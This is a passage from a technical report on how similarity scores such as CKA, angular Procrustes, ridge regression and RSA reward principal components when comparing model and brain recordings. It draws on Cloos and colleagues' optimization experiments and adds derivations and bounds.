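Cloos and colleagues also test how many principal components (PCs) of the recordings a decoder needs. They project the recordings onto the first PC, then the first two, and so on up to 20, and decode all four task variables each time. The decoder needs at least several PCs to recover all the information about these variables, so a dataset that reproduced only the first one or two would lose some of it. This led them to suspect that CKA and some forms of regression score close to 1 when a dataset reproduces only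 the top few PCs, and they then tested this by tracking each PC separately.

### Ridge penalties from 1 to 10,000

Researchers who compare models with brains normally add a penalty, cross-validation or both to plain regression. Cloos and colleagues repeated the Siegel experiment with cross-validated ridge regression at $\lambda=1$, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With the weakest penalties, the score came close to 1, but $Y$ still did not encode the task variables as well as the recordings did.

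For Gaussian noise the size of the Siegel dataset, a penalty of $\lambda=1$ shrinks the contribution of the strongest direction by less than 0.1 percent and that of the weakest by about 4 percent. A penalty of $\lambda=10{,}000$ shrinks contributions by between 87 and 99.8 percent. Regression with $\lambda=1$ is therefore close to plain regression with held-out rows, and the optimizer can change those rows too.

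Why stronger penalties do better is less clear. The optimizer can offset any penalty by enlarging $Y$, so the penalty's strength mostly affects the path $Y$ takes and how long it takes to reach a given score. Cloos and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and it would be premature to read their results as a recommendation for a particular $\lambda$. The experiment does show that regularizing and cross-validating a regression score is not enough to ensure that high-scoring data include the task variables.

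### Synthetic data that decode better than the recordings

Some optimized tables did something nobody had asked for. Their decoding accuracy rose above that of the recordings they were imitating.

$Y$ might be a less noisy copy of the recordings if the optimizer picks up the signal, including the cue, before the noise. Cloos and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on the Mante data by keeping only the first $N$ PCs of the recordings, with $N$ up to 100, and decoding the cue from them. Dropping the smallest PCs raised the accuracy slightly, but not to the level of a synthetic dataset with an angular Procrustes score of 0.9.

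This test rules out only one kind of denoising. Cutting PCs removes noise along the deleted directions but not along the ones that remain. The recordings had also already lost their smallest components when Cloos and colleagues condensed them for the analysis. They conclude that a more complex form of denoising is probably involved and needs further investigation.

The synthetic table in this comparison had an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 against the recordings, which leaves only about 2 percent of the variance unmatched. Whatever makes the cue easier to decode must therefore lie in a small part of the data. This advantage must disappear at a score of exactly 1, because the two tables then differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

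That change of scale suggests another possible cause, which Cloos and colleagues do not examine. Some machine-learning libraries, including scikit-learn, penalize large weights in logistic regression by default, and the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the data. CKA and Procrustes scores don't depend on overall scale, so $Y$ need not have the same scale as the recordings. If the classifier used such a penalty, it could perform differently on two tables with identical information. Rescaling both tables to the same total variance before decoding would be an easy way to check this.

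Whatever the cause, the anomaly weakens the 90 percent mark as a definition of a good score, because a table that overshoots the recordings passes the mark without encoding the cue in quite the same way.

### How much the counterexample supports

The Siegel result proves that a table can have a CKA near 1 and still lack much of the information about the cue, whichever optimizer found it. But a counterexample is no reason to assume that high-scoring models usually lack the task variables. Even in these experiments, $Y$ reached the 90 percent mark on the Mante data with all six measures.

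The thresholds are less secure than the counterexample because they were measured along Adam's optimization paths, and another optimizer might pick up the cue earlier or later. A score above the threshold also does not guarantee that the cue is present. Suppose the linearly readable part of the cue accounts for 1 percent of the variance in a set of recordings, and someone deletes exactly that part. The remaining data have an NBS of $\sqrt{0.99}$ with the original, which is an angular Procrustes score of 0.94. This is far above the 0.5 or 0.8 at which optimized datasets encode the cue, yet the cue can no longer be read out linearly. Angular Procrustes does better than CKA in these experiments, but it can fail in the same way.

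Logistic regression detects only what a weighted sum can extract, so "missing" in these experiments means "not linearly readable", not necessarily absent. In the idealized dots task, for example, a table that encodes motion, color and choice does not help a linear classifier identify the cue. A nonlinear classifier could reach 75 percent accuracy overall, because whenever motion and color point to different answers, the choice shows which of them the monkey followed.

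In both dots datasets, averaging over repeated trials removes much of the trial-to-trial variability that a brain has to deal with, so the accuracies do not measure how well the cue could be decoded from a single trial. The reaching data do contain individual trials. Accuracies are also less precise for the Siegel data than for the Mante data, because each Siegel test fold has only eight or nine rows. Averaging over 11 time bins improves precision less than 11 independent tests would, since neighboring bins contain similar responses.

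One could avoid the classifier altogether. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compare the readouts of one chosen target instead of averaging over many. For a target $z$, with one number per stimulus, and the penalty that yields linear CKA, the agreement between the two readouts is proportional to

$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$$

In the earlier example, $Y$ copies a PC with 90 percent of the variance and lacks one with 10 percent. If the cue follows the missing PC, this quantity is zero, although the CKA is 0.994. A researcher who knows which variable matters could report this quantity alongside the overall score. However, their theory covers regression targets, and they leave classifiers such as logistic regression for future work.

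High scores with poor decoding can also occur without any optimization. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, compared full populations of neurons with small subsets of the same neurons. Some subsets were spread across all the population's response types, and others came from a few groups of neurons that respond alike. Correlation-based measures, including CKA, stayed near their maximum for both. But in recordings from mouse visual cortex during moving gratings, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each response by the most similar labeled responses, had an accuracy of 0.80 with the spread-out subset and 0.20 with the clustered one.

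Adding a decoding test to a similarity score would catch that case, but it would miss another that Bertram and colleagues constructed. They trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits, and for half of the networks they added a training term that pushed neurons tuned to the same digit to respond alike. Both groups classified about 98.5 percent of the digits correctly. The average CKA between ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary and modified networks, and a Procrustes measure also showed no significant difference.

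The groups nevertheless differed in how their responses were distributed across neurons. Bertram and colleagues treated each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses to the stimuli, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. By this measure, similarity was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.502 between modified and ordinary ones. The modified networks also classified slightly fewer heavily blurred digits correctly, 28 percent compared with 32 percent for the ordinary networks.

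## Which components each score rewards, and how soon it saturates

Cloos and colleagues tracked how well the synthetic dataset $Y$ fits each principal component (PC) of the reference dataset $X$ as the score rose, to test whether a high score requires more than the top few PCs.

### A target with two components

Cloos and colleagues first optimized noise toward a small target based on the Mante recordings, using angular Procrustes, CKA, angular CKA and plain regression. The target has only two columns, which one can picture as the firing rates of two neurons over time in six conditions. One dimension encodes the choice and the other encodes the motion of the dots.

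Under all four scores, $Y$ fitted the first PC increasingly well as the score rose. $Y$ acquired the second PC, which has less variance, at moderate scores under angular Procrustes but only at high scores under CKA, angular CKA and regression.

Cloos and colleagues then made four versions of the target, keeping the variance along the first PC the same and progressively reducing it along the second. When the two variances were about equal, $Y$ captured both PCs at similar scores under angular Procrustes, CKA and regression. As the second PC's variance decreased, $Y$ still captured it effectively under angular Procrustes, but only much later under CKA and regression.

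"Later" here means at a higher score, not after more optimization steps. The horizontal axis of these plots is the score, so they don't show how long a run took. A run that acquires the second PC at an angular Procrustes score of 0.7 may need more steps to get there than another run needs to reach a CKA of 0.99. For someone interpreting a published score, the score at which a run acquires each PC is more useful than the number of steps, because it indicates what a system with the published score might still lack.

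### Thresholds in the recordings

The same pattern appeared with real recordings as targets. For the Mante, Siegel and Majaj data, Cloos and colleagues plotted each PC's threshold against the share of variance that the PC explains. The PC threshold is the score at which the fit is halfway between its starting and maximum values. The PC with the most variance had the lowest threshold. On the Mante data, a PC with 1 percent of the variance had a much lower threshold under angular Procrustes than under CKA. Judging by the thresholds, angular CKA was also more sensitive to small PCs than CKA was.

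These results are consistent with the missing cue in the Siegel data. Decoding the task variables from the recordings requires at least several PCs, and a dataset optimized for CKA captures the lower-variance PCs only when the score is near its maximum.

### Random targets with the same variances

Cloos and colleagues replaced the Siegel and Majaj recordings with Gaussian noise with the same variance along each principal component (PC). The noise contains no stimuli, cues or time courses, yet its PC thresholds closely matched those of the real data. The distribution of variance across PCs therefore largely determines when $Y$ captures each one.

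For plain gradient ascent, the match follows from a symmetry, though Cloos and colleagues call it surprising. Multiplying both $X$ and $Y$ from the left by the same rotation, one that mixes the rows and keeps the column means at zero, doesn't change $X^\top Y$, CKA, NBS, plain regression or the fit to any PC. Gaussian noise is also equally likely in every orientation. Two targets with the same PC variances differ only by such a rotation of the rows and a rotation of the columns, so on average they give the same curves. The argument does not cover cross-validated regression, which depends on which rows are held out, or the Adam optimizer, which treats each entry separately.

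These scores therefore do not favor components that are relevant to the task. A component that reflects only the passage of time affects the score as much as a component of equal variance that carries the cue. The smaller the PCs that carry the cue, the higher the score must be before $Y$ encodes it.

### The cost of losing one component

To explain why CKA depends so heavily on large PCs, Cloos and colleagues asked how much a score falls when noise replaces a single PC. Write the reference dataset as

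$$X=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\lambda_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of PC $i$, $u_i$ is its pattern across the rows, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is its variance. Let $\tilde X_k$ be a copy of $X$ in which a random pattern $w$ of length 1 replaces $u_k$. The variance along every PC stays the same, but the information in PC $k$ is gone.

For CKA, the derivation starts from a formula by Kornblith and colleagues, which compares every pattern $u_i$ in $X$ with every pattern $\tilde u_j$ in the other table and weights each comparison by both variances:

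$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\langle u_i,\tilde u_j\rangle^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|\tilde X_k\tilde X_k^\top\|_F}$$

Each unchanged pattern matches itself perfectly and is at right angles to the others, so it contributes $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator. Cloos and colleagues assume that the noise pattern $w$ is nearly orthogonal to every $u_i$ and therefore contributes almost nothing. This gives

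$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

For NBS, the numerator is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top\tilde X_k$. In the coordinates of the PCs, this matrix has the entries $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle u_i,\tilde u_j\rangle$. Under the same assumption it is diagonal, with $\lambda_i$ in every position except position $k$, which holds zero. Therefore

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

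The loss in CKA is proportional to the square of the PC's variance, and the loss in NBS to the variance itself. For a PC with a tenth of the variance of another, the loss is a hundredth as large under CKA and a tenth as large under NBS.

Harvey and colleagues' comparison of CKA and NBS gives another way to see this. They show that NBS is at least as large as CKA computed on the matrix square roots of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and that the two are equal when the square roots commute. Taking the square root turns each $\lambda_i$ into $\sigma_i$, so the squared weights $\lambda_i^2$ in CKA become $\lambda_i$.

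The near-orthogonality assumption holds better with more rows. In a table with $n$ rows, a random pattern typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ with any given $u_i$, which is 0.05 for the 462 rows of the Siegel data. The leading errors from these overlaps cancel between numerator and denominator in the CKA formula but not in the NBS formula, where the true value is typically higher than the formula gives by up to $\sqrt{\lambda_k/((n-1)\sum_i\lambda_i)}$. For a PC with 10 percent of the variance in a table with 462 rows, the excess is at most about 0.015. Cloos and colleagues replaced single PCs with noise in all five sets of recordings, and the scores closely followed the predicted curves.

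### A shared time course and a small cue

Suppose that 90 percent of the variance in a recording follows a time course common to all conditions, and the remaining 10 percent distinguishes the two cues. If noise replaces the cue component, the data contain no information about what the monkey had to judge. CKA is still

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.81}{0.82}=0.988$$

The third column of the table below lists this case, and the second gives the general loss, with $T=\sum_i\lambda_i$ and $S=\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. The last column lists the largest single PC that could be pure noise in a dataset that scores 0.99, if the reference has a participation ratio $T^2/S$ of 10.

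| Score | Loss when noise replaces PC $k$ | Score with noise in place of the cue | Largest PC that can be noise at a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | $\lambda_k^2/S$ | 0.988 | 3.2% of the variance |
| Angular CKA | about $0.90\,\lambda_k/\sqrt S$ | 0.90 | 0.35% |
| NBS | $\lambda_k/T$ | 0.90 | 1% |
| Plain regression, in-sample | $\lambda_k/T$ | 0.90 | 1% |
| Angular Procrustes | about $0.90\sqrt{\lambda_k/T}$ | 0.71 | 0.012% |

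The regression row assumes that $Y$ has far fewer columns than rows, since otherwise noise would fit part of the missing component by chance.

CKA saturates even sooner when the missing variance is spread over many PCs. Suppose the reference again has a participation ratio of 10, and $Y$ copies all of it except 100 PCs that each hold 0.1 percent of the variance, a tenth in total. The regression score is then 0.90 and the NBS is 0.949, but the CKA is 0.9995, because the squares of those 100 small variances add up to very little.

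Removing a large PC has the opposite effect. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) removed the leading PC from a representation, and the CKA with the original fell to 0.27. Deleting a PC without replacing it with noise gives a CKA of $\sqrt{1-\lambda_k^2/S}$, so the leading PC must have accounted for about 93 percent of $S$, the sum of squared variances. Its share of the total variance could have been far smaller. For example, removing a PC with 30 percent of the variance would cause the same drop if the other 70 PCs had 1 percent each.

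### What the arccosine changes

The angular scores in the table are more sensitive to small PCs than the scores they come from, because the arccosine is very steep near a perfect match. If a similarity is $1-\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, the angle is about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Taking the angle therefore turns a loss proportional to $\lambda_k^2$ into one proportional to $\lambda_k$, which is why angular CKA behaves much like NBS in the 90/10 example. It also turns a loss proportional to $\lambda_k$ into one proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so angular Procrustes responds to a small PC roughly in proportion to its standard deviation.

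For PCs with a large share of the variance, angular Procrustes falls roughly linearly with that share, as NBS does. This is because, as Cloos and colleagues point out, the arccosine is nearly a straight line when NBS is low.

### How gradient ascent picks up components

The sensitivity formulas describe how much a score drops when a finished copy loses a PC, but not how an optimizer starting from noise acquires that PC. The derivation in this subsection is original to this report, not a result from Cloos and colleagues. It assumes plain gradient ascent with very small steps, not Adam.

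Regression is the simplest case. The plain regression score is exactly the average of the fits to the individual PCs, weighted by their variances:

$$R^2=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{T}\,R^2_{\mathrm{PC}_i}$$

The score's gradient is a sum of the gradients of the fits to individual PCs, each weighted in proportion to the PC's variance. Improving the fit to a PC by a given amount raises the score in the same proportion.

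For CKA, let $a_i=u_i^\top Y$ be the amount of pattern $u_i$ in each column of $Y$. The gradient of CKA has two terms, one that multiplies $Y$ by $XX^\top$ and one that subtracts a multiple of $YY^\top Y$. Along pattern $u_i$, the first term equals

$$u_i^\top XX^\top Y=\lambda_i\,a_i$$

so the pull is proportional to the PC's variance and also to the amount of the pattern that $Y$ already contains. This is exponential growth at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i$. The second term mixes and rescales the columns of $Y$ but does not change which patterns they can combine to form, and the fit to each PC depends only on those patterns. At any point in the run, the fits are therefore the same as those of

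$$e^{\tau XX^\top}Y_0$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting noise and $\tau$ increases as the run proceeds. In the 90/10 example, by the time the shared time course has grown a thousandfold, the cue pattern has grown only by a factor of $1000^{1/9}\approx 2.2$.

Growth under NBS is additive. Its gradient contains the term $XQ^\top$, where $Q$ is the rotation that best aligns $Y$ with $X$. Along pattern $u_i$, this term is a vector of length

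$$\|u_i^\top XQ^\top\|=\sigma_i$$

however much of the pattern $Y$ already contains. The pull scales with the PC's standard deviation, so in the 90/10 example the time course has a threefold advantage over the cue instead of a ninefold one.

Under NBS, $Y$ is always a blend of its starting noise and a rotated copy of the entire reference dataset $X$. The best rotation never changes during the run, because the rotation that best aligns the starting noise with $X$ also perfectly aligns the part of $X$ that $Y$ has copied so far. The copy includes every PC in its correct proportion from the first step, and the larger PCs rise above the noise sooner.

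The difference between multiplicative and additive growth is greatest when a component is entirely missing. If $a_i=0$, CKA's gradient toward PC $i$ is zero, while NBS still rises in proportion to the amount added. If $Y$ copies the time course in the 90/10 example but lacks the cue, adding a trace of the cue with 0.1 percent of the reference's variance raises NBS by 0.010 and CKA by 0.0001. NBS has a kink where a component is missing, so it has no single gradient there. *Quasi-Hankel low-rank matrix completion* (2015) gives the general rule for the nuclear norm, which has a set of valid gradients wherever a singular value is zero. Random starting noise almost never lacks a pattern completely, so an optimization run will normally avoid the kink.

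### Predicted thresholds for the two-component target

These equations predict the score at which $Y$ should fit the second PC halfway. For NBS, the halfway point comes when the copied variance along that PC equals the noise variance along one dimension of $Y$. With $p$ columns and many more rows, this happens at

$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+p\,\lambda_i/T}}$$

In the 90/10 example, the regression score is $0.9+0.05=0.95$ when $Y$ captures the full time course and half of the cue's variance. The CKA value is approximate and assumes about 1,000 rows. By the time the cue emerges, the optimizer has shrunk the second dimension of $Y$ to a few percent of the variance of the first, and the CKA score is already very high.

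| Score that the optimizer raises | Second PC half fitted, equal variances | Second PC half fitted, 90/10 variances |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| CKA | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Angular CKA | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| NBS | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The predictions agree with what Cloos and colleagues saw. Both PCs appear together at moderate scores when the variances are equal. When the variances are unequal, the second PC appears late under CKA, angular CKA and regression, and much earlier under angular Procrustes.

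Part of the advantage of angular Procrustes comes from its scale. Taking the arccosine only multiplies the gradient by a positive factor. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that, with infinitesimally small steps, such a factor changes how fast the parameters move but not the path they follow. The lower threshold for angular CKA therefore reflects only a change of scale, as does the difference between NBS and angular Procrustes.

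Cloos and colleagues compare CKA with angular Procrustes in much of their analysis. Differences between these two scores reflect both the change from cosine to angular units and a real difference in what the optimizer learns. In the 90/10 example, the thresholds are 0.995 for CKA and 0.73 for angular Procrustes, a gap of about 0.26. With both scores in cosine form, the thresholds are 0.995 for CKA and 0.91 for NBS.

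This second comparison still uses two different scores. A fairer comparison applies the same score to both tables when each fits the cue halfway. At that point, the table from the NBS run has an NBS of 0.91, and the table from the CKA run has an NBS of about 0.97. Their CKA values are 0.89 and 0.995, respectively. A real difference remains, but it is smaller than the original curves suggest.

### How Adam complicates the picture

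Cloos and colleagues used Adam, so the derivation for plain ascent describes their experiments only approximately. Rescaling the gradient of any one parameter by a constant does not change Adam's updates (Kingma and Ba, 2014). On the first step, every entry of $Y$ moves by nearly the same amount, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction.

PCs can still grow at different rates under Adam, because Adam equalizes the step sizes of individual table entries, and a PC is a pattern across many rows. A large PC determines the sign of most entries' updates. But where its contribution is weak, a smaller PC can determine the sign, and those entries move as far as any others. A small PC can therefore have more influence than under plain ascent.

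Once $Y$ has acquired the large PCs, the gradients shrink and Adam gradually takes larger steps relative to the gradients. This helps it pick up small PCs in fewer steps than plain gradient ascent would need, which is another reason not to read the PC curves as learning times.

Rotating the columns of $Y$ does not change CKA, NBS or plain regression scores, and plain gradient ascent from a rotated start follows a rotated version of the same path. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam lacks this property and is consistent only under reordering of the coordinates. With Adam, two starting tables that differ only by a rotation can follow paths that are not rotations of each other.

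Different optimizers can find different components. Singh compared nine optimizers on recovering a matrix with only three nonzero singular values from incomplete measurements. Plain gradient descent and three other methods that respect rotations all reached an error below 0.3. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude. Its solutions also had more dimensions than gradient descent's, so gradient descent's preference for a few strong components did not carry over to Adam. This setting differs from direct optimization of a score because Singh started from values near zero, while Cloos and colleagues start from full-sized noise.

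Under plain ascent, the Gaussian targets must produce the same curves as the recordings because of the symmetry under rotation. Adam breaks that symmetry, but the curves still matched closely, so Adam's dependence on coordinates seems to have little effect on when $Y$ acquires each PC of these recordings. Adam's thresholds may still differ from those of plain ascent, since Adam could shift the thresholds for the recordings and the Gaussian targets by the same amount.

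A direct test would be to repeat the experiments with an optimizer that keeps Adam's adaptive steps but is rotation-equivariant. Singh uses a version of Adam with a single adaptive step size for all parameters. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) describes another variant, for parameters that form vectors. If the PC thresholds did not change, one could attribute them to the scores with more confidence.

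### CKA as an average over decoding targets

Linear CKA is also the average agreement between penalized readouts of random targets, as Harvey and colleagues showed in their work on decodable information. Their derivation explains why a complete failure on one target can go unnoticed. For a target $z$ and a readout $Xw$, the best weights maximize

$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac b2\|w\|^2$$

The first term measures how well the readout lines up with the target, and the second penalizes large weights with a strength $b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^*=X^\top z/(nb)$, so the readout is

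$$Xw^*=\frac{1}{nb}XX^\top z=\frac{1}{nb}\sum_i\lambda_i\langle u_i,z\rangle\,u_i$$

The penalized readout weights each PC's share of the target by that PC's variance. If the cue lies along a PC with 10 percent of the variance, its readout is one-ninth as strong as that of an equally large target along a PC with 90 percent of the variance.

For a target $z$, the inner product of the readouts from $X$ and $Y$ is proportional to $z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$. If the entries of $z$ are random, uncorrelated and have the same variance, the average of this inner product is proportional to $\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle$, the numerator of CKA. Normalizing that average gives linear CKA.

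In the 90/10 example with noise in place of the cue, the readouts of the time course agree perfectly and contribute 0.81 to the sum. The readouts of the cue do not agree at all, so they contribute 0 instead of the 0.01 that a perfect match would add. Dividing 0.81 by the maximum of 0.82 gives the CKA of 0.988. Losing the cue completely barely lowers the score because the cue accounts for so little of the maximum.

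The choice of targets also matters. Because their entries are uncorrelated, the average includes every possible assignment of numbers to rows, even targets that jump at random from one 50-millisecond bin to the next. The 462 rows of the Siegel data allow 461 independent targets after centering. The cue is one of them, and the formula gives it no more weight than targets that no monkey or brain area would need.

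Harvey and colleagues show that if the penalty is on the activity of the readout instead of the size of its weights, the same calculation gives the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method that finds matching directions in two datasets whatever their variance. In the 90/10 example, the time course and the cue would then count equally, and the score would be 0.5. But a direction consisting only of recording noise would count just as much as the cue. Combining both penalties gives weightings between those of CKA and CCA.

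Harvey and colleagues also consider the target on which two systems agree least, an obvious place to look for a hidden failure. The agreement on this target is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $XX^\top YY^\top$. When recordings have fewer columns than rows, some targets cannot be read out from $X$ at all, and agreement on them is zero even if $Y$ is an exact copy of $X$. The minimum can therefore be zero whether $Y$ is missing a cue or matches $X$ perfectly.

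A more promising option for a known task is to change the distribution of targets. Harvey and colleagues give the average agreement for any distribution as

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(XX^\top K_z\,YY^\top\big),\qquad K_z=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$$

up to a constant. CKA corresponds to setting $K_z$ to the identity matrix. A researcher studying the dots task could instead build $K_z$ from the motion, the color, the cue and the choice, so that the average covers only these four variables. To keep a variable with a strong readout from dominating the others, one would also have to normalize each variable separately.

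## Optimizing two scores at once to see which constrains which

Cloos and colleagues optimized synthetic data toward chosen values of two scores at once to test whether a high value of one, such as CKA, guarantees a high value of another, such as angular Procrustes. Optimizing one score at a time cannot settle this, because each run follows only one route to a high score. Two scores are coupled if a high value of either guarantees a high value of the other, and independent if neither guarantees anything about the other. The guarantee can also run in only one direction.

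### Steering toward a pair of targets

For two scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ with target values $t_A$ and $t_B$, the Adam optimizer adjusts the synthetic dataset $Y$ to solve

$$\min_Y\;\big|s_A(X,Y)-t_A\big|+\big|s_B(X,Y)-t_B\big|$$

Setting the targets to 0.9 for CKA and 0.3 for angular Procrustes, for example, tests whether a dataset can match the recordings well on one score and badly on the other. Cloos and colleagues repeat the run for a grid of target pairs and record both scores throughout. Plotting one score against the other gives a curve for each run, and the outer edge of all the curves marks the range of values the two scores can take together.

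The joint objective uses absolute errors because, in practice, squared errors left the scores further from their targets. This is probably because the gradient of a squared error shrinks as a score nears its target, so the other score dominates the updates.

If a run passes through a pair of scores, a dataset with those scores exists. The true range of possible pairs may be larger than the traced one, because the optimizer can get stuck where every small change that improves one score worsens the other, even though a very different $Y$ would meet both targets. A single dataset found by joint optimization can therefore disprove a proposed bound on one score given the other, but establishing a bound requires a mathematical proof.

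### What a high Procrustes score guarantees

With the Siegel recordings as the reference $X$, a high angular Procrustes score always came with high CKA and plain regression scores, but a high score on either of those did not guarantee a high angular Procrustes score. When angular Procrustes was 0.9, plain regression was above 0.9, whereas datasets with a regression score of 0.9 had a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. Cloos and colleagues report the same pattern for CKA in their shorter conference paper, where an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 puts CKA above 0.9 but a CKA of 0.9 is compatible with many Procrustes scores.

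For plain regression, the guarantee is easy to prove. Regression picks the best of all linear maps from $Y$ to $X$, and a rotation followed by rescaling is one of those maps. Regression must therefore do at least as well as the best rotation, which gives

$$R^2\ge\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)^2$$

An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to an NBS of 0.988, so $R^2$ is at least 0.976. A high $R^2$ does not guarantee a high angular Procrustes score, because regression can undo any stretching. In the earlier 90/10 example, if $Y$ contains both the shared time course and the cue but the cue accounts for 99 percent of its variance, the regression score is still 1, while the angular Procrustes score is 0.27.

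For CKA, the guarantee depends partly on the angular scale. Suppose $Y$ contains the same two patterns in nearly equal amounts, 51 percent time course and 49 percent cue. The NBS is 0.90 but the CKA is only 0.79, so an NBS of 0.9 doesn't ensure a CKA of 0.9, even with only two components. An angular score of 0.9 is much stricter, and this dataset scores only 0.71 on that scale.

Unlike the plain regression score, the cross-validated ridge regression score could vary independently of angular Procrustes, so a high value of one did not guarantee a high value of the other. The scale of $Y$ alone could produce much of this independence, because it changes the effect of a fixed ridge penalty but does not affect Procrustes. A rescaled copy of $X$ always has an angular Procrustes score of 1, but its ridge score is near 0 if the copy is tiny and near 1 if it is greatly enlarged. Similarly, enlarging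 the $Y$ with the stretched cue brings its ridge score close to 1 and leaves its Procrustes score at 0.27. Holding the total variance of $Y$ fixed during the runs would show how much independence remains without the effect of scale.

### CKA and representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists often use representational similarity analysis (RSA) where machine-learning researchers would use CKA. They measure how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli, collect the results in a dissimilarity matrix, and compare the matrices of two systems. RSA is a family of scores because researchers can choose both the measure of dissimilarity and the way to compare the matrices.

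One member of the family is identical to linear CKA, as Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, pointed out. Let $K=XX^\top$, and let $k$ be the column of its diagonal entries. The matrix of squared Euclidean distances between responses is

$$D=k\mathbf 1^\top+\mathbf 1k^\top-2K$$

Subtracting the row and column means from $D$ removes the first two terms, because one is constant along each row and the other along each column. This leaves $-2$ times the centered $K$. The factor of $-2$ cancels in the cosine between two such matrices, so the cosine equals linear CKA. Joint optimization confirmed the equivalence.

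Cloos and colleagues found that CKA and RSA were mostly independent without the centering step, or when the dissimilarity matrices were compared by correlation instead of cosine. Changing only the comparison method also made two RSA scores differ.

Three stimuli can show how far the variants can diverge. Suppose one system places them on a line at 1, −1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances between the three pairs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second.

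| Score | Value for these two systems | Relation to CKA in joint optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | – |
| RSA, centered, cosine | 0 | Equivalent |
| RSA, uncentered, cosine | 0.33 | Mostly independent |
| RSA, correlation across pairs | −1 | Mostly independent |

Williams (2025) reports in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that no arrangement of three points in a plane brings the uncentered cosine below about one third. Distances are never negative, so the uncentered cosine between two distance matrices is usually positive even when the systems are as dissimilar as possible. Williams considers this inflation arguably undesirable but leaves open whether researchers should always center.

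Scores can be "mostly independent" under direct optimization, but they are usually related in practice. *Contravariance Theory* cites a comparison by Soni and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.64 between RSA and CKA across a set of models. The two scores are correlated partly because duplicating or amplifying a feature changes its weight in both.

### Why high CKA permits low Procrustes

Harvey and colleagues derived bounds that explain the asymmetry between CKA and Procrustes. Scale both datasets to a total variance of 1, so that the kernels $K_X=XX^\top$ and $K_Y=YY^\top$ have a trace of 1. The decoding distance $d$ is the root-mean-square distance between the best penalized readouts of a random target from $X$ and from $Y$. With the penalty that corresponds to CKA, it equals $\|K_X-K_Y\|_F$. The squared Procrustes distance $P^2$ is what remains between the datasets after the best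 rotation, and it equals $2-2\,\mathrm{NBS}$. The bounds are

$$2-\sqrt{4-\mathcal R\,d^2}\;\le\;P^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,d,\qquad \mathcal R=\frac{\|K_X-K_Y\|_*^2}{\|K_X-K_Y\|_F^2}$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the participation ratio of the difference between the kernels, not of either dataset. It measures how many dimensions the difference is spread over. Its minimum is 2, because kernels with equal traces have the same total variance, so a kernel with more variance than the other in one dimension must have less in at least one other.

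For the upper bound, one rotation that aligns the datasets gives a squared distance of $\|K_X^{1/2}-K_Y^{1/2}\|_F^2$, so the best rotation gives a squared distance no larger than this. The Powers–Størmer inequality for matrix square roots then bounds this quantity above by $\|K_X-K_Y\|_*$, which equals $\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,d$ by the definition of $\mathcal R$.

The same decoding distance of 0.1 can therefore mean very different things.

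| Participation ratio of the difference | Squared Procrustes distance | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 to 0.14 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.13 to 0.71 | 0.45 to 0.77 |

Two pairs of datasets illustrate the upper limits. In one pair, $X$ and $Y$ share a single component with 93 percent of the variance, and each has one private component with the other 7 percent. In the other, the shared component has 65 percent of the variance, and each dataset spreads the remaining 35 percent evenly over 25 private components. The decoding distance is 0.1 for both pairs. CKA barely changes, from 0.994 to 0.988, but the NBS falls from 0.93 to 0.65. CKA is therefore much less sensitive than Procrustes to a disagreement spread over many small components.

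In the other direction, rearranging the lower bound gives

$$d^2\le\frac{4P^2-P^4}{\mathcal R}\le 2P^2$$

A small Procrustes distance thus always means a small decoding distance, regardless of the number of dimensions. Harvey and colleagues present this as a formal version of what Cloos and colleagues observed.

A small decoding distance does not always mean a high CKA, though, because CKA also divides by the sizes of the kernels. A kernel with trace 1 and participation ratio $\gamma$ has a Frobenius norm of $1/\sqrt\gamma$, so a given distance matters more when $\gamma$ is large. Taking this into account gives

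$$\mathrm{CKA}\ge\sqrt{1-2\gamma\,(1-\mathrm{NBS}^2)}$$

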